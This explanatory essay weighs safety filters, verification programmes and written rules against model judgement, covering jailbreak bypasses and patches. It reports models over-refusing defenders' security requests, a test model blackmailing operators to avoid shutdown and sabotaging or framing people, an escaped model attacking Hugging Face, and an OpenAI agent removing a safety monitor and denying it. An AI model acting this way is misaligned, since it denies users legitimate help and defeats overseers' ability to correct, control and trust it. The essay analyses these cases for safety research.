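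Hugging Face did not know at first which model had powered the attacker. Bianco wrote in August that it was an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test for which OpenAI had deliberately removed its safeguards. The incident is good evidence that filters can obstruct defenders, but little evidence of how criminals choose their models. It also shows what a highly capable model can do without safeguards.

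Models were already refusing defenders' requests before Fable 5 and the Hugging Face attack. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (March 2026) used 2,390 real examples from a college competition in which students defend computer networks. Models refused defensive requests containing security-related words 2.72 times as often as requests with the same meaning in neutral words. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening systems against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. The study concerns models' safety training rather than Fable 5's classifiers.

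The same study found that models refused more often when users said they had permission to do the work. This frustrates honest users, but a claim of permission is weak evidence because an attacker can make the same claim. A filter that reads only the conversation can't check whether it is true.

### When wider blocking helps

Wider blocking makes the public safer only if it hinders attackers more than it hinders defenders. A rough formula separates the parts of that judgement:

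net benefit = G × (a × h − d × b) − F

Here, *a* is the number of attackers' requests that a filter blocks, and *h* is the average harm each would have helped to cause. *d* is the number of defenders' requests it blocks, and *b* is the average harm each would have prevented. *G* is the share of the model's help that people can't get elsewhere, from 0 to 1, and *F* is the harm the interruptions themselves cause.

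If other models do the job equally well, G is zero and only the loss F remains. According to Anthropic's own tests, this was true of the flaws in Amazon's report. Blocking those answers made defenders switch models without denying attackers anything, unless the same bypass would also have exposed harder flaws.

When G is above zero, the answer depends on who is asking and how much harm is at stake. If one blocked request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, blocking breaks even only if that request threatens about 1,000 times as much harm as each defender's request prevents. A request that helps someone make a pandemic pathogen could easily meet that standard, but a request to find an ordinary bug probably would not. This is a good reason to accept more false positives in biology than in everyday coding.

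The formula treats both groups as equally able to switch. Bianco argues that attackers have the advantage, because they can choose an open-weight model that doesn't refuse them, while most security teams lack the expertise to change models during an incident. Attackers lose something if the open models are weaker, but Bianco says these models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. As the gap closes, G falls, and a filter that was worthwhile at launch can end up doing more harm than good, even if its code hasn't changed.

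This evidence supports one version of the strong claim, that a filter can leave the public less secure by blocking defenders, but it does not show how often that happens. It consists of one well-described incident, a study of refusals and testimony from security specialists, some of whom sell alternatives. None of it measures whether more attacks succeeded because a filter had blocked a defender.

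### Checking people instead of requests

A penetration tester and a criminal may send identical requests, so developers have begun to check who is asking. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program loosens the cyber safeguards for approved users. In October 2026 Anthropic expanded the program into three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
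|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, longer at present |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None |

This addresses the problem that *Defensive Refusal Bias* identified, because the company can check a person's identity and employer once instead of relying on what they claim in each conversation. A filter can then be less strict for verified people while staying strict for everyone else.

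Verification has its own drawbacks. Individual applicants need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must have security controls, and applicants for Red Team Access need further evidence, such as professional certificates or public research. A testing firm without an established reputation must have been registered for at least a year. Security firms need separate approval to work for clients. Anthropic requires most participants to let it keep their data for monitoring, which may deter teams that handle confidential evidence. Approved users may still run into blocks on work their tier allows.

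Although two days is quick for an application, it is a long wait during a break-in, so a team that hasn't already enrolled gets little help when it most needs it. The lowest tier also covers incident response and malware analysis, which Anthropic had called benign in July. This suggests that the ordinary classifiers still interrupt such work often enough that defenders need an exemption.

Loosening safeguards for approved users also makes their accounts more valuable to steal. Anthropic's rules appear to address this risk. Applicants for Defense Access must use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys, the codes that give software access to the model, at least every seven days. The programme will ban long-lived keys from 15 December 2026.

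Verification also gives AI companies power over a market they don't otherwise belong to. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described how selective access lets them help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Moussouris expected that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos, including those that need it most. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of US organisations could use it.

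The company has tried to reach some of the others through products. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that business customers could scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Anthropic's Claude Security service, and that the company was offering $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. A customer who receives a list of flaws and suggested repairs doesn't need unrestricted access to the model. But Hugging Face's team needed a model that could analyse an attack in progress, which a scanning service wouldn't have provided.

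### One bypass, one patch

How much a patch hinders honest users depends largely on how closely the bypass resembles ordinary work. A filter can block a jailbreak written in bizarre text with few false positives, because honest users rarely write that way. Amazon's researchers had asked for code repairs, which many honest programmers also request.

The costs also accumulate if a company adds a new filter for every bypass. If each patch wrongly blocked 0.05% of harmless requests, hardly anyone would notice one. After 20 patches with unrelated errors, the total would be

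1 − 0.9995²⁰ = 0.00995

or nearly 10,000 requests in a million. The biology update avoided this build-up, because Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier on examples of both harmful and harmless requests.

By September, Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to do most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June. Less than three months after the suspension, ordinary users could again use Fable to find flaws, and the new version was more capable. Anthropic still blocked the writing of exploits, a restriction the Amazon report had also tested. But its decision to permit flaw-finding suggests that the June patch had blocked a good deal of work the company considered worth allowing. The patch may have been necessary to persuade the government to lift its order, but that benefit is separate from making attacks harder.

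## Do more written rules make the model itself safer?

When someone bypasses a filter, a company can write a new rule for the model instead of patching the filter. That rule can affect any answer the model writes, including answers on subjects the company didn't consider.

A filter that only blocks can't create a new jailbreak, but a rule can. Let A be the set of prompts that get a harmful answer before the company adds the rule. The rule makes some of these prompts fail, and they form a set R. It may also make other prompts work for the first time, and they form a set N. The successful prompts are then

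(A − R) ∪ N

Suppose 40 prompts in a million worked as attacks before a company added a rule, and the rule stops 15 of them. If it also lets 5 new ones work, the total falls to 30 and the rule has helped. If it lets 25 new ones work, the total rises to 50 and the rule has done harm. If the company retested only the original 40 prompts, it would see a drop from 40 to 25 in both cases.

A rule with an exception can give attackers new prompts to try. If a company tells its model to help with break-ins only when the user is an authorised tester, attackers know to pose as one. This doesn't always work, since the models in *Defensive Refusal Bias* refused more often when users claimed permission. Training on a rule may also teach a model something the company didn't intend, which is harder to spot than an exception.

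### The case for explicit rules

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI separates hard rules, which users and developers can't override, from defaults, which they can. Every rule and instruction has an authority level, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. A hard rule therefore overrides a request for help building a bomb. If a user asks the model to insult them for fun, it should generally comply, because the policy against abuse has less authority than the user's request.

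OpenAI argues that written rules let people tell whether a surprising answer is a mistake or intended, and give testers a list of behaviours to measure. Rules also help when the model lacks information. It has only the current conversation to work from, which rarely shows who the user is or what they will do with the answer.

OpenAI argues that even a very intelligent model needs more than an instruction to be helpful and safe, because intelligence doesn't settle how to trade one value against another. Such a short instruction would also give people nothing specific to argue about and leave the model to decide what to refuse. These are persuasive reasons to publish rules, but they are weaker evidence that rules improve the model's behaviour, since OpenAI writes the Spec mainly for human readers.

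Fixed rules also help against the many jailbreaks that offer the model a reason to make an exception. If a rule allows no exceptions, the quality of the reason shouldn't matter. But the model must have learned the rule well enough to recognise a disguised request that falls under it.

OpenAI tries to make models safer through a method called deliberative alignment. It trains a reasoning model on the text of its safety policies, so that the model works through the relevant policy before it answers. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), OpenAI reported that this made models harder to jailbreak and also reduced their refusals of harmless requests. That is good evidence that written rules can reduce both kinds of error, at least when the model learns to reason about them. OpenAI now calls such techniques helpful but incomplete.

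In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct to guide the development of its own models from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). It also bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. A model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Testers could check this fairly easily, but Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so nobody can say how well it works.

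### The case for judgement

Anthropic relies more on explanation. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its models, and is separate from the constitutions it uses to train classifiers. Anthropic wrote it primarily for Claude, whereas OpenAI wrote the Spec mainly for people. *Claude's new constitution* (2026), which introduced the January version, stresses that the constitution explains Anthropic's intentions and the reasons behind them.

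Anthropic argues that nobody can write a rule for every situation, and that a model which knows why a rule exists can handle cases the rule doesn't cover. It also worries that training a model on a rigid rule could have unintended effects. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help when a user raises an emotional subject. A model trained to do this even when it doesn't help the user might learn to put protecting itself ahead of the person it is talking to, and do the same on other subjects.

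Anthropic still keeps a few absolute limits, including one against helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. It accepts that these limits may occasionally lead to the wrong answer, because it values predictability more in the cases they cover.

OpenAI has moved some way towards this view. In October 2026 it reorganised the Model Spec around five values, led by faithfulness to human intent, and dropped most of its style rules, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. The company wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". But the new Spec warns against models privately deciding what somebody really wants. The model should point out consequences the user may have overlooked, then let them decide.

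Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, thinks the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic has, if anything, widened. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he notes that the Spec still consists of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character, and that OpenAI removed sections asking the model to love humanity and be curious. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. If he is right, the examples are weakest for conflicts between two of the Spec's values, where they are most needed.

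### How many rules can a model follow?

A long rulebook might fail because the model can't follow all of it. Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) measured this with IFScale, a test in which a model writes a business report under up to 500 instructions, each requiring it to include a particular word. Accuracy fell as the number of instructions rose, and at 500 the best model followed 68% of them.

Even if a model rarely breaks any one rule, it becomes more likely to break at least one as more rules apply. If it follows each rule 99% of the time and its lapses are unrelated, the chance that it follows all n rules that apply to an answer is 0.99ⁿ. The number of pairs of rules that could conflict is n(n − 1)/2, which grows much faster than n.

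| Rules that apply | Chance of following all of them | Pairs that could conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 45 |
| 50 | 61% | 1,225 |
| 100 | 37% | 4,950 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 124,750 |

The middle column overstates the problem for safety rules. Every instruction in IFScale applied to every report, but a rule about weapons doesn't apply to a cake recipe. A model trained on 500 rules may need only three of them for a given answer. Leaving out a word is also a poor proxy for helping with a crime, and models have improved a lot since IFScale appeared.

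Conflicts between rules are a more serious worry, because an attacker can choose a request that sets two particular rules against each other. Most pairs of rules will never conflict, but if one pair in 1,000 did, 100 rules would contain about five conflicts and 500 rules about 125. The people writing the rules would have to find those conflicts before attackers did.

OpenAI's tests give some reason to doubt that long rulebooks overload a model. The company tests its models on scenarios that cover as many statements in the Spec as possible. It reports that compliance has improved over time, and it has also expanded the Spec since the first version in 2024. These results don't establish that the extra rules caused the improvement, because the models also became more capable over the same period and the tests put older models at a slight disadvantage by judging them against newer policies.

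Some rules have little to do with safety. One goal of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) was to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. Other rules make up for weaknesses that later disappear. OpenAI used to advise models to show their work before answering difficult calculations, but newer models learn to do so without the advice. A company can drop a rule like that without making its model less secure.

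A rule can also have no effect. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a system prompt that encouraged refusal, and it made no measurable difference. They used a small, old model, and a current one might do better, but a company that adds a sentence to its system prompt shouldn't assume the sentence works.

### Two sensible rules and one request

Suppose a company gives its model these two rules:

- Never help anyone get into another person's account or device.
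- If someone may be in danger, give them practical help to stay safe.

A woman writes that her former partner may have put tracking software on her phone. She asks how to find it and how to get into the account that receives her location, so she can see what he knows. The second rule favours helping her, but the first forbids part of what she asks for.

A model trained on the rules alone might follow whichever rule's training examples most resemble the message. Messages about tracking software and other people's accounts look like the ones it learned to refuse, so it might refuse everything and leave the software on her phone. Ranking the second rule above the first would trade this mistake for another serious one, because a stalker who claims to be in danger could then get help breaking into his victim's account.

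The company could instead write a third rule, allowing people to inspect their own devices but not enter anyone else's account. That would settle this request, but not one from a parent who finds a stranger's messages on a ten-year-old's tablet, or from a son trying to open his late mother's email. OpenAI handles some conflicts by adding a rule like this. The Spec notes that the rule against lying can conflict with the rule to be warm, and tells the model to be polite but not tell white lies. This works well when the rule writers have anticipated the conflict.

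A model trained on the reasons for its rules could do better without a third rule. If it has learned that the first rule protects people from intrusion and the second protects them from violence, it can recognise that searching her own phone is not an intrusion. It could explain how to search the phone safely, decline to help with the account, and suggest that she keep the evidence for the police.

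But it could also reason its way to a bad answer. The account belongs to a man who is apparently spying on her, so opening it might seem to serve both purposes. An abuser who told the same story about his victim would then get the same help, because the model can't check either story. Two users with the same problem might also get different answers because one described it more movingly, and neither could point to a rule the model had broken.

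*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such reasoning. In a fictional test, a model learned that its operators were about to shut it down and that one of them was having an affair. It acknowledged that using the affair as leverage could be blackmail, called this an "ethical gray area", and went ahead because its main goal was to serve American interests. The model followed one written instruction too single-mindedly and used its reasoning about ethics to excuse doing so.

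### What training on correct answers teaches

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested models on fictional dilemmas in which the model, acting as an agent, could pursue its goal by blackmailing somebody, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. The researchers wanted to stop this behaviour.

They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving properly in very similar dilemmas, which lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new examples, giving the assistant an extra instruction for each answer, such as to think carefully about its role and be open about uncertainty. This led it to explain its ethical reasoning more fully. The researchers removed this instruction before training, so the new model learned from the explanations without ever receiving the instruction.

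The most efficient method used a different kind of example, in which a user faced the dilemma and asked for advice, and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer in line with the constitution. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Correct actions in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
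| Correct actions with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The examples of advice did as well as the largest set of similar dilemmas while using about one twenty-eighth as much text. The constitution contributed a lot to their quality. In the last step of preparing them, Claude compared each answer with the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

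Separate automated audits looked for misbehaviour in other situations. Training on dilemmas like the test improved the test score but not the audit results, while the model trained on advice did best overall in the audits. Anthropic had seen the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model it trained on dilemmas resembling the test. That model hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the newer training.

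Kutasov and colleagues call training on such dilemmas risky, because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. A company could create the same problem by writing a rule for each failure its testers find. The model's test scores would rise, but the company would lose a test that might have revealed the model's other failures. Tuning a filter to known attacks can make test scores misleading in a similar way, but it doesn't change how the model behaves elsewhere.

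The researchers also trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories in which AIs behaved well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefit of training on constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from scores on its answers.

Models also learned the contents of the constitution better from ordinary documents than from conversations containing the same information. Kutasov and colleagues suspect, but haven't confirmed, that a model trained on the conversations may learn that its character makes things up when asked about its values. If so, a company could make a model less honest by teaching it the right words about honesty. This explanation resembles Anthropic's worry about rules that teach an unintended lesson.

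### Rules or reasons?

These results favour teaching reasons, but they don't show that a model is safer with fewer rules. Kutasov and colleagues compared correct actions with and without good explanations, and never varied the number of rules. The successful training also taught the model why it should respect rules, as well as how to think beyond them. The instruction that produced the best examples told the assistant to be deeply opposed to deviating from established guidelines, and to leave the final decision to humans when it found a rule unjust.

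The experiments also measured misbehaviour that the model chose itself, and a model that no longer blackmails people might still fall for a jailbreak. Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly on a specific jailbreak. They criticise that method only when the failure is part of a broader problem.

Anthropic was testing an approach it already preferred, on its own models, and mostly on older or smaller ones. It later became more cautious. In the *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote for the team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement that no new experiment supports, but it comes from people with an inside view of the training. Teaching a model reasons may generalise better than teaching it correct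 actions and still generalise poorly.

OpenAI has similar trouble with its rules. It acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave unexpectedly in a new situation. When it published the October rewrite, it said its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, as Constantin noted, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

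### Are rules riskier than filters?

The strong claim that an added safeguard can make a system less secure is more plausible for rules than for filters, because a rule can do harm directly by changing how the model answers other requests. Kutasov and colleagues' results support the milder conclusion that training on correct answers to known cases can achieve little beyond those cases. Their audits didn't show that such training made the model worse overall. The blackmail came from a goal in the system prompt that wasn't written as a safety rule.

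A direct test would train copies of one model on 10, 50 or 250 safety rules and give half of the copies reasons for the rules. Adaptive attackers would then try to jailbreak every copy. The testers would need to count both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests, and to include subjects that none of the rules mention, where an unintended lesson would show up. Neither *Teaching Claude Why* nor OpenAI's tests of the Model Spec make this comparison.

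The case for an absolute rule is strongest for requests for help with weapons that could cause mass deaths, where Anthropic and OpenAI both use one. Few people have a good reason to ask for such help, and one mistake could be catastrophic. An explanation probably helps the model more than another prohibition with requests like the one about the tracked phone, where the right answer depends on details that no rule's author could list.

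Mistakes in a filter are also easier to undo than mistakes in training. A company can switch off a bad filter and have the same model as before, and it can delete a bad rule from a system prompt almost as easily. If it has trained the model on a bad rule, it has to return to an earlier copy or train the model again, and it may not know which of the model's other behaviours came from that rule.
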